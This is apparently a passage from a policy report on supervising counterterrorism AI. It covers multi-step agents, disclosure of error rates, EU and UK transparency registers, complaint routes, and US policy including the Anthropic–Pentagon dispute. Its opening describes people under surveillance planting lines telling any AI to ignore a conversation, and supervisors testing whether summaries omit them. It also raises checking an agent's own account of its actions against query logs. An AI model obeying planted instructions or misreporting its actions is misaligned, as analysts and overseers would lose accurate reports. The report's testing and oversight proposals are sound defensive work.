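The people under surveillance can also influence the model. Someone who suspects that an agency is reading his messages might add a line telling any AI to ignore the conversation, and some models may follow that instruction. The supervisor can plant messages like this and check whether the summaries omit them.

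### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Given one suspicious message, it might look up the phone's owner, search travel records and read the messages of the owner's contacts, then show the analyst only a report that recommends an investigation.

Mistakes accumulate over such a chain. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chain is right only about 82% of the time. In practice, one wrong step often causes others. If the agent attributes the phone to the wrong man, every later search will be about him, and the report may be coherent and detailed but entirely about an innocent person. Testing each part separately is not enough, because statistical guarantees for individual systems may not hold for the combined system, as Powell and Oswald note.

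Intrusion accumulates too. An agent that reads the messages of 20 contacts, and then those of 20 contacts of each, has read the messages of up to 420 people because of one message. The panel's list covers part of this, since it includes a question about whether human judgement is involved when a result triggers further data collection or another AI tool. For an agent, the supervisor should turn that question into a rule that an analyst must approve any step that opens a new person's data or sends information outside the agency. Analysts could not properly check every step if the agent took 15,000 a day, and would soon be clicking "yes" without looking.

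For a sample of cases, the supervisor can compare the agent's description of what it did with the logs of the databases it searched. The logs provide evidence, rather than just the agent's assurance, because they record each query whether or not the agent mentions it. She can also plant an error in the middle of the chain, such as the wrong owner for a phone number in a test case, and see whether the analyst notices it in the finished report. If analysts rarely do, the agency needs a human check earlier, when the agent identifies the phone's owner.

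Supervisors could themselves use AI to search logs of this size. Computer Weekly mentions detecting inappropriate use of databases as one possibility, although Calder says this falls outside the panel's remit. A model could read all 15,000 actions and pick out the hundred that most need an inspector's attention. The inspector would then have the same problem as the analysts, because the model might pass over the worst actions, so she would also have to read a random sample of the rest.

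## How much can be disclosed, and how can a wrongly flagged person complain?

An agency that shows its logs and error rates to a supervisor will usually keep them from everyone else. Some of this secrecy protects operations and informants, but some mainly protects the agency from criticism. Telling the two apart requires knowing exactly what the agency would disclose and to whom.

### Who can safely know what

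The table shows a reasonable division between four audiences. Most governments disclose less than this.

| Information | The public | The affected person | A court | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, with the same exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Its purpose | In general terms | In general terms | In full | In full |
| Error rates | Yearly totals and false positive rates | The same | All that bear on the case | All, with the test data |
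| Criteria | Types of data used, and criteria ruled out | The same | In full, in a closed hearing if necessary | In full |
| Reasons for one decision | No | A summary, after a delay if necessary | In full | In full |

Terrorists already assume that border police screen bookings, so confirming it tells them very little. Disclosing a system tells them more if it reveals an ability they didn't know about, such as reading messages on an app that its users believe is secure.

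Yearly totals and error rates don't help terrorists much either. Suppose the agency with the message ranker announced that it flags 2,000 messages a day and that 17% of the flags are correct. A plotter still wouldn't know how to word a message to keep it out of the top 2,000. Detection rates are more sensitive once the agency breaks them down. If it disclosed that the ranker catches only half of the relevant messages in Somali, plotters who speak Somali would know to use it. The agency could instead publish false positive rates by language, which show whose messages are wrongly flagged most often, and give the detection rates only to the supervisor and the courts. A plotter might guess from the false positive rates that the ranker handles Somali badly, but he wouldn't learn how many threats it misses.

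The agencies' argument is much stronger for the criteria. In the earlier example of a points table for passengers, paying cash added two points and holding a return ticket subtracted one. Anyone who had read the table could lower their score by paying by card and buying a return. Disclosure does less damage when a criterion is hard to avoid, such as where a traveller flew last year. An agency can also safely disclose what it doesn't use. Saying that the software ignores religion and political opinion doesn't help a terrorist, and a supervisor can check the claim.

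Agencies have the strongest reason for secrecy when people ask about their own cases. If ten members of a terrorist cell each asked whether the police had flagged them, truthful answers would tell the cell which members could still travel unnoticed. If the police refused to answer only the flagged members, they would reveal the same thing, so agencies often "neither confirm nor deny" to everyone, including people they have never heard of. This reason weakens with time, because telling an innocent person why they were stopped usually does much less harm once the police have arrested the cell or closed the inquiry.

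The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives several reasons for withholding information, including that disclosure could prejudice law enforcement, let people game a process or harm someone's commercial interests. Agencies also promise confidentiality to informants and foreign partners, which is a good reason to withhold a report that would identify an informant, but not to withhold a false positive rate. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* argues that turning the techniques of policing and border control into state secrets simply increases impunity. That is a fair objection to hiding a system's purpose or error rates, but it does not resolve the problem of the return ticket.

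### The closed section of the EU database

The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and their suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, which the public will be able to search. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the European Commission and the national regulators responsible for those systems may see, according to the amended text in the Commission's *Article 49*.

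The closed section, which only officials can read, holds less detail than the public one. Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list of fields and marks those not required for police and border systems. An entry in the closed section will give the supplier, the product's name and purpose, whether it is in service, and the countries that have it, but not the data the system uses or how it works. A police force must register its own name and link to the supplier's entry but, unlike other public bodies, need not summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Neither section has a field for error rates.

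The gap is widest for systems that a supplier has classified as not high-risk, perhaps because they only do preparatory work for an analyst. The supplier must still register such a system, but for police and border uses the entry doesn't state which exemption the supplier relied on. To find out why a supplier considered a summarising tool exempt, a regulator would have to ask for the supplier's assessment.

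Police lobbied for some of this secrecy. Statewatch obtained a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group that senior police officers set up. According to the document, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes" in the governments' negotiating position, including exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems. Lobbyists tend to overstate their influence, but the document does show that the police wanted these exceptions.

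The database does not exist yet. The Commission will not set it up until the second half of 2027, according to a July 2026 report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 did not postpone the article on registration, so it is unclear when the duty to register begins.

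The same regulation changed how equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights get documents. They can now request them from the market regulator, which must obtain them from the supplier or the police if necessary. This could help an equality body that suspects that a face recognition system discriminates. But equality bodies cannot normally read the closed section, so they have to find out some other way that the system exists before they can ask about it.

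### What Britain publishes

The UK is more open, at least for government departments. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires them to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted 125 published records in 2026.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers security tools in principle. For example, software that scores people or objects for risk during a customs scan needs a record. To decide what to withhold, departments consider what they would release if someone requested the full record under freedom of information law. If they would release only part of it, they publish that part, and may describe the data in broad terms or mark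 an entry "EXEMPT: National security". If they would neither confirm nor deny that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

A reader can therefore tell when a department has withheld an entry, but not when it has withheld a whole record. The government expects withheld records to be rare, and could make that easier to believe by publishing how many there are and showing those records to IPCO. The policy also doesn't apply to organisations that freedom of information law doesn't cover, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Local police forces may publish records but do not have to.

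The public has to rely mainly on the watchdogs' statistics for information about the intelligence agencies. IPCO reports that it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants in 2024, and it publishes figures for its inspections, refusals and errors. These figures show how often agencies use their legal powers, but little about how they use AI. A single warrant could cover the ranker for months while it scored 100,000 messages a day. IPCO could also publish the number of AI systems it has inspected and the range of false positive rates it found, without naming a system or an agency.

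Governments sometimes withhold documents even from the supervisor. In 2023, the foreign secretary refused to disclose Foreign Office assessments to Leveson. The government eventually released them, which suggests that it could have trusted him with them from the start.

### A refused visa

Suppose Rana, an engineer in Amman, applies for a Dutch visa to visit her sister in Rotterdam. Germany objects because its police software has linked her phone number to a terrorism suspect. The suspect gave up the number two years ago, and the phone company later assigned it to Rana.

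Rana at least knows that she was refused a visa. A 2020 CJEU ruling requires the Dutch authorities to tell her which country objected and on what ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. She might learn that Germany considers her a threat to internal security, but not learn about the phone number or the software. A Dutch court cannot decide whether the German objection was justified, so she would have to challenge it in Germany.

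A person whom an agency only watches may never find out. Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, IPCO tells a person about an agency's error only if it caused them significant prejudice or harm and it is in the public interest for them to know. None of the errors that the intelligence agencies and the National Crime Agency reported in 2024 was serious enough. An "error" here means a failure to follow the legal rules, so if an agency collected Rana's data lawfully and its software drew the wrong conclusion, there may be no error to report.

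In *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), the International Network of Civil Liberties Organisations (INCLO) says it wants authorities to tell affected people when and how they use AI. The demand, as worded, has no exception for ongoing investigations. A workable rule would let the agency delay the notice while disclosure could endanger an investigation, but require a judge to approve each extension. The agency would then have to keep justifying the delay, and Rana would eventually learn about the flag.

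Until then, she can use indirect access, in which a regulator checks her file for her. Under the EU's 2016 directive on police data protection, she can ask the police for her data. If they refuse, she can ask the data protection authority to check whether they are handling it lawfully. The authority may tell her only that it has made the necessary checks and that she can go to court. She would get the same answer whether the police had no data about her, held data lawfully, or had just deleted incorrect data.

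Belgian authorities refused a man security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations. He asked the body that supervises police data to check his file, and it told him only that it had done so. In November 2023 the CJEU ruled that such a reply is a binding decision and that he must be able to challenge it in court. This lets people like Rana go to court, but it doesn't solve her main problem. The regulator can see the phone number but has no reason to think it changed hands. Rana could prove that it did with one letter from her phone company, but she doesn't know the number matters.

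### Complaining to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal

If Rana's sister lived in Manchester and British officers questioned Rana at the airport, Rana could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears claims about covert surveillance and the intelligence agencies. The tribunal could examine any secret collection and analysis of her data that led to the stop. Complaining is free, and she would not need evidence. Rabinder Singh, who led the tribunal for seven years until 2025, writes in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025) that complainants often need only set out what they know or believe.

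The tribunal then investigates. Agencies must give it the documents it requires, and it can ask IPCO to inspect an agency without warning. In one case, a police force said it held no relevant information. IPCO's inspectors checked this by going to its offices, interviewing staff and searching the records. If the tribunal finds unlawful conduct, it can award compensation or order the agency to destroy data.

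The tribunal can hear secret evidence without Rana or her lawyer. When it does, it may appoint a barrister, called counsel to the tribunal, who can question the agency's witnesses and argue for disclosing more of the evidence. Some other British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded person's interests but normally cannot discuss the secret evidence with that person. Counsel to the tribunal has a similar role but assists the judges and does not represent Rana. Counsel might ask how the agency knows that the number is still the suspect's. The most useful step would be to persuade the tribunal to give Rana a "gist", a short summary such as "the concern relates to your telephone number".

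Few complainants win. The tribunal decided 1,240 cases from 2017 to 2021 and found for the complainant in about 1% of them, and in none in 2020 or 2021, according to doc.surf's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, an unofficial compilation. These figures cover complaints against police forces and councils as well as the intelligence agencies. Singh gives no percentage for later years but calls the number of successful cases "relatively small" yet significant.

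The low rate could arise without any bias towards the agencies, because a court that requires no evidence will attract many complaints from people whom nobody is watching. In 2021 the tribunal dismissed 70% of its cases as frivolous or vexatious. It is more worrying that, as The Register (2016) reported, the tribunal upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until complainants could rely on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The tribunal had the power to demand the agencies' files all along. Apparently, nobody could ask the right questions until outsiders knew in general what the agencies were doing, which is a strong reason to disclose at least which AI systems exist and what they are for.

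Most complainants who lose learn very little. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes* explains that "no determination" can mean either that no agency did anything to the complainant or that an agency did something lawful. About 48 people received this answer in 2021. Its ambiguity protects investigations from the cell of ten, but it is a poor result for Rana. The tribunal decides whether the agency acted lawfully, not whether the flag was correct. If it found the agency's conduct lawful, she could get "no determination" while the wrong phone number stayed in her file.

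*Civil Society*, a chapter of an earlier review of British surveillance law, reports critics' complaints that the tribunal lacked technical expertise and ordinarily gave no reasons for rejecting a case. Since the end of 2018, complainants have been able to appeal some decisions on points of law. The tribunal can also get technical help through IPCO and its advisory panel. It should use that help routinely in AI cases, because a judge who reads only the agency's description of a model cannot tell how often the model links the wrong people.

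Closed hearings also depend heavily on the agency's honesty, because the person who could contradict it is excluded. Leveson's investigation into the case of MI5's informant Agent X found that MI5 officers had failed in their duty of candour and their legal duties of disclosure. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, MI5's lawyers had not explained these duties to the people whose information went into witness statements. In an AI case, the tribunal could reduce this risk by having IPCO's inspectors take the log entries for the flag directly from the system.

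### When a flag becomes a lead

If a flag leads to a prosecution, the defendant has a right to a fair trial and usually has a lawyer, but the flag may never appear in the case. Suppose a detective gets a man's name from face recognition software and puts the man's photograph in a line-up, where a witness picks him out. The detective's report starts with the witness's identification, so the lawyer challenges the witness's eyesight without knowing that software was used.

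The witness's identification adds less to the case than the jury will think. Suppose the police compared a blurred image with five million photographs, using software that wrongly matches one innocent face in a million. The search would return about five innocent people, plus the culprit if his photograph was in the database. All of them would look like the man in the image, so a witness who saw the culprit could easily pick an innocent one from the line-up.

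The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how much the details of a facial recognition search can help a lawyer challenge a match. Police were looking for a man who had stolen a watch from a shop. According to INCLO, the software ranked Williams's photograph only ninth among the likely matches, but the analyst decided that it looked most like the thief. The police ran two other searches. One returned 243 candidates without Williams among them, and the other, of an FBI database, returned nobody. The police still arrested him in front of his wife and children. These details undermine the match almost completely. A lawyer who knew only that the software had matched Williams could have said little against it. This was a shoplifting case, but police can use the same kind of search to identify a terrorism suspect.

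INCLO, whose members generally oppose police face recognition, says that if police do use it, they should treat a match only as a lead and investigate independently before they question or arrest anyone. This rule is sensible, but it can make the problem of hidden leads worse, because a detective may see no reason to put a match in the file if it isn't evidence. Police should therefore also be required to record every AI lead, and prosecutors to disclose its existence to the defence, or at least to the judge.

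To challenge a match, the lawyer needs the original image, the full list of candidates with their scores, the threshold, the software version, and its error rates on images of similar quality. She also needs the searches that failed and the log of who reviewed the match and for how long. With these, an expert can repeat the search and see whether the defendant still comes up.

Summaries are harder to challenge. The man with the vegetable garden could face trial over messages that a model had summarised, leaving out his complaint about the poor soil. Prosecutors in many countries must disclose material that helps the defence, but a prosecutor who has read only the summary doesn't know about the complaint. His lawyer would need the original messages, or someone with clearance to search them for her. British law also generally bars intercepted messages from criminal trials. The messages could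 start the investigation, but the jury would see only what the police found afterwards, such as fifty kilograms of fertiliser in a shed.

Agencies argue that disclosing how a tool works could help future suspects evade it, and suppliers may claim trade secrets. A judge can often address both concerns by letting a security-cleared expert test the software in private and report only the results. If the agency cannot accept such a test, the prosecution should drop the charges that depend on the AI lead, unless the other evidence is enough to support them.

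## How has supervision in the United States held up since 2025?

Supervision of counterterrorism AI in the United States has weakened since January 2025. President Donald Trump dismissed three members of the main specialist watchdog, leaving it without a quorum, and in 2026 he replaced detailed rules on AI in national security with more general ones. The courts and Congress have resisted more. Congress allowed a surveillance law to lapse in June 2026, although the law still has practical effect.

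### From a list of banned uses to NSPM-11

In October 2024, President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the national security departments to issue guidance on governing their AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed rules.

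The framework banned nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status. Intelligence reports based solely on AI output had to carry a warning, which partly met the need for labels that the Five Eyes working group had identified in 2023.

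With certain safeguards, agencies could use AI for other "high-impact" purposes, such as classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, job or right to enter the country. Before using a system for this, an agency had to show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, test it in realistic conditions, check for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, and train staff not to rely on it too much. Where feasible, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it.

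Nearly all of these controls were internal. The officials who checked compliance worked for the agencies, and the framework gave affected people no right to sue. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for a year at a time, although departments had to publish the number of waivers. Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following the safeguards. Biden had left office three months earlier, so the framework is better evidence of what his administration wanted than of what the agencies did.

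Trump signed a replacement for Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Political expression | No profiling or tracking solely because people exercised their rights | No AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
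| Classifying someone as a terrorist | Allowed with tests, training and human oversight | No specific rule |
| Immigration status | AI may not make the final decision | No specific rule |
| Reports based only on AI | Must warn the reader | No specific rule |
| Testing | Required before high-impact use, including for bias | Required for all systems, with standard methods due in 120 days |
| Accountability | Chief AI officers, governance boards and oversight officials | Commanders and heads of agencies |
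| Published information | Yearly number of waivers, and oversight reports as far as secrecy allows | No yearly figures, and some rules go into a classified annex |
| Suppliers | Must describe their data if the agency cannot see it | Must not be able to disable a system, or change it without government approval |

Both documents require testing, trained staff and respect for the Constitution. Some of the banned uses are still illegal even though the list of bans has been removed. An agency that used AI to punish Americans for their opinions, for example, would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But some of the other bans were only policy, so unless another rule applies, an agency can now circulate a report written entirely by AI without telling the reader.

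The new ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since the law already prohibited it. The old rule against political profiling was more useful to an official who wanted to refuse an order, because it described the forbidden conduct. NSPM-11 also refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while the 2024 bans mostly protected "individuals". This matters in counterterrorism because many of the people agencies watch are foreigners.

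Some safeguards may return. The White House ordered officials to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by early September 2026. The policy should follow the rules for other federal AI as far as "appropriate". Those rules require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses, so following them closely could restore much of the framework. But officials can decide that a particular safeguard is not appropriate for secret work.

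In the memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The 2024 framework did require a lot of paperwork, and some of it may have delayed useful systems without making them safer. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argues that the new text only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That is somewhat too harsh on the testing requirements, which could be strict once officials have written them, but it is fair to the accountability section, which makes senior officials responsible without providing for anyone outside their agencies to check what they do.

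### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was the outside body best placed to do that checking. Congress set it up after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to examine whether counterterrorism programmes protect privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. The Board can see classified material and publish reports, but its recommendations, like those of most of the expert watchdogs described earlier, are not binding.

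These reports can still influence Congress. In 2023 the Board published a study of Section 702, the surveillance law discussed below, and a majority of its members recommended that a court approve searches for Americans' messages. In 2024 it began to examine AI in counterterrorism and held a public forum on it in July. A study of AI could have shown the public which kinds of system the agencies use and how often those systems make mistakes, as the Board's earlier reports did for other secret programmes.

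In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with one member. The Board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum it can't adopt a report or open a new investigation, though its remaining staff continue to work.

Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued. The law that created the Board doesn't explicitly require the president to have a reason for removing a member. But in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the dismissals unlawful, because he thought the Board could not do the job Congress gave it if the president could dismiss its members at will. The government argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officials. In July 2025 a federal appeals court put Walton's ruling on hold while the government appealed.

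Both legal positions are arguable, but if the president can dismiss members at will, the Board may avoid the programmes that most need examination, because a member who criticises a secret programme is criticising the president's own agencies. A court victory for the dismissed members would not restore the lost time, and AI has changed a great deal since the Board's forum in 2024.

### Searching for Americans' messages

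Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners the agencies believe are abroad. Once a year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approves "certifications" that set the scope of the collection. The agencies then choose the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview by the community site anoni.net, cites official estimates of 349,823 targets in 2025.

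The agencies may not target Americans under this law, but they collect many Americans' messages. If a target in Istanbul writes to his cousin in Ohio, the agency gets both sides of the conversation. FBI staff can later search the collected data for the cousin's name or email address without a warrant, though they need internal approval under procedures that Congress wrote into law in 2024.

The FBI's own count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34% to 7,413 in 2025. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence described the 2025 number as having "slightly increased". All of these figures depend on what the FBI counts as a search.

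In March 2026, the surveillance court approved the current certifications but objected to filtering tools that analysts use on the collected data. The court's order is not public, but the general problem is that a filter can do the same thing as a search. An analyst could open the Istanbul target's messages and filter them to show only those exchanged with the number in Ohio. She would be reading an American's messages, just as if she had searched for the number. But if her agency did not treat filtering as a search, she might not need approval, and the annual count would not include what she did.

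Language models make searches for Americans' information harder to regulate. An analyst could ask a model to summarise what all of a surveillance target's American contacts think about a war, without typing anyone's name or number. A rule that applies only when analysts enter an American's identifying details would not cover this request, even though the answer could reveal more than a search for one person.

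### A law that lapsed and surveillance that did not

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that many Democrats had withdrawn their support after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Others had wanted stronger privacy protections for years.

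The surveillance continued because the law allows collection until the existing certifications expire, and companies must still hand over data. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the current approval runs until 17 March 2027. An expiry date is one of Congress's strongest tools for supervision because the government has to win a vote to keep its power. The nine extra months reduced that pressure but also gave lawmakers time to negotiate without an abrupt loss of intelligence.

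In November 2026, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), some Democrats who support Section 702 were also in a hurry because the midterm elections had gone well for critics of the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that if Congress waited until 2027, it would pass "a very different 702".

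More than 25 civil society groups opposed attaching the renewal to the defence bill. They want agencies to get a warrant or another court order before searching for Americans' private communications. They also want to stop the government from buying personal information from data brokers when it would otherwise need a court order to get it. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and a long-standing critic of the law, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform.

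A warrant requirement would protect the cousin in Ohio but not the target in Istanbul or the target's friends in Berlin. To protect the cousin fully, Congress would also have to define a search broadly enough to include using filters and asking a language model questions. Otherwise, analysts could use those methods to find the same messages without violating the requirement.

The defence bill also includes the annual intelligence authorisation act, in which Congress sets rules for the intelligence agencies. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but both chambers still had to approve it and send it to the president. The intelligence act is one of nine divisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of the divisions is named after Section 702, though a renewal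 could be part of the intelligence act or the division for "Other Matters".

Combining so much legislation in one bill makes Congress likely to pass rules for intelligence agencies every year, but members cannot easily vote against one surveillance power without voting against the whole defence budget. The bill's military research section includes a pilot programme for software that helps secure the data in AI systems. This could prevent leaks, but a secure system can still flag the wrong people.

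### Foreign students and their visas

Reports of "Catch and Revoke", the AI screening of student visa holders' social media, led to fears that software was choosing people for deportation. The court record supports the claim that officials targeted people for their political speech, but it is much weaker evidence that AI chose them.

In *AAUP v. Rubio*, associations of university teachers and scholars sued over the arrests and attempted deportations of pro-Palestinian students and academics. On 30 September 2025, after a trial, Judge William Young of the federal court in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that senior officials had used their immigration powers to target non-citizens for protected speech, and that this had frightened others into silence.

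Peter Hatch, a senior official at Homeland Security Investigations, testified at the trial that analysts had received a list of more than 5,000 people. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports on people from the list. A political website and a team of analysts could therefore produce the targets without AI.

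Officials were punishing lawful speech even when they identified the right student, so more careful human review would not have helped. Officials had detained several people before a court asked why the agency was looking for people like them.

AI may still have had a role that the trial did not reveal. In October 2025, three trade unions brought a separate case over the monitoring of visa holders' social media, alleging that the government was using AI and other automated tools to find people with disfavoured opinions. Whether or not the allegation is true, a lawsuit like this can force an agency to explain how its software works.

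Another operation in 2025 shows how much harm simple matching can do. Immigration officials compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI crime database and got about 6,400 matches, as they told a federal judge that April. They then ended many students' official records, which put them at risk of losing their right to stay. Some of them had only minor charges that a court had dismissed. After many students sued, the government began to restore the records.

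About 0.5% of the students were matched, close to the share of air passengers whom the EU's software flagged in 2019. The European analysts rejected most of their flags, but the American officials acted on many matches without finding out what had happened in each case. Better AI would not have fixed the problem, because the database check did not involve a sophisticated model and someone still had to read the court records.

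### NSPM-7 and domestic terrorism

On 25 September 2025, Trump signed NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal agents and local police, to investigate networks that organise or pay for political violence. The memorandum followed several attacks, including the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk earlier that month.

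The memorandum is controversial mainly because it links violence to broad political views. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the themes common to the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender. It also invites the attorney general to recommend groups for designation as domestic terrorist organisations, although US law has no equivalent for purely domestic groups of the procedure for designating foreign ones. In December 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi ordered the FBI to compile a list of groups that may be involved in domestic terrorism.

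These documents establish the government's priorities and a plan for a list, but they do not order anyone to use AI. The fear is that agencies will use language models to search social media posts, donations and membership records for the listed opinions. The concern is reasonable because agencies could do this cheaply with existing technology, but it is a prediction about how they will carry out the memorandum.

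Such a search would be a poor way to find terrorists because terrorists are so rare. Suppose that 30 million adults have posted something that a model would classify as anti-capitalist, and that 300 people are planning political violence. Even if all 300 had posted such views, only one flag in 100,000 would identify someone planning violence. The agency would have a list of 30 million people with a political opinion and almost no information about which of them were dangerous.

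A search that began with evidence of violence would be much more useful. If police found messages about buying explosives, a model could help identify the other people in the conversation. The 2024 framework distinguished between the two searches by banning the tracking of people solely for exercising their rights. Since June 2026, an official who wants to stop the first search has had to rely on the Constitution, the Privacy Act and the FBI's own investigative rules. These still offer some protection, but a court can apply them only after someone outside the agency discovers the search.

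### A supplier that refused

Public bodies now supervise government AI less, and some of the limits on it have come from the companies that sell it. The most important test of those limits so far is the dispute between the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms of that use. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that can select and attack targets without human control.

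In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude instead of setting its own restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address".

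He probably meant practices like buying data from brokers. An agency may be able to buy phone location records, shopping histories and public posts without a warrant. In the past, few agencies had enough staff to combine them for millions of people, but a model could do so in a few days. US law has no general rule like Germany's that treats such combined analysis as a separate intrusion.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could threaten military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition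 for some agencies, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully understand.

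The court found other signs that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. The day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. The judge stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but found the much wider punishment illegal.

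The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law, a 2018 act on government supply chain security. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during an armed conflict.

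On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had emphasised that AI is unpredictable. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to test a model before relying on it, but it applies to every supplier of large language models, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and accepted its competitors. The other reason was that officials no longer trusted the company, and the two courts disagreed about how far judges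 should question that judgement.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not yet decided. For now, the appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its systems, while the California ruling rejects the wider bans.

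### Should a company set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democracy. Hegseth said that "unelected tech executives" must not have a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises a similar argument that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made in court. The think tank argued that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

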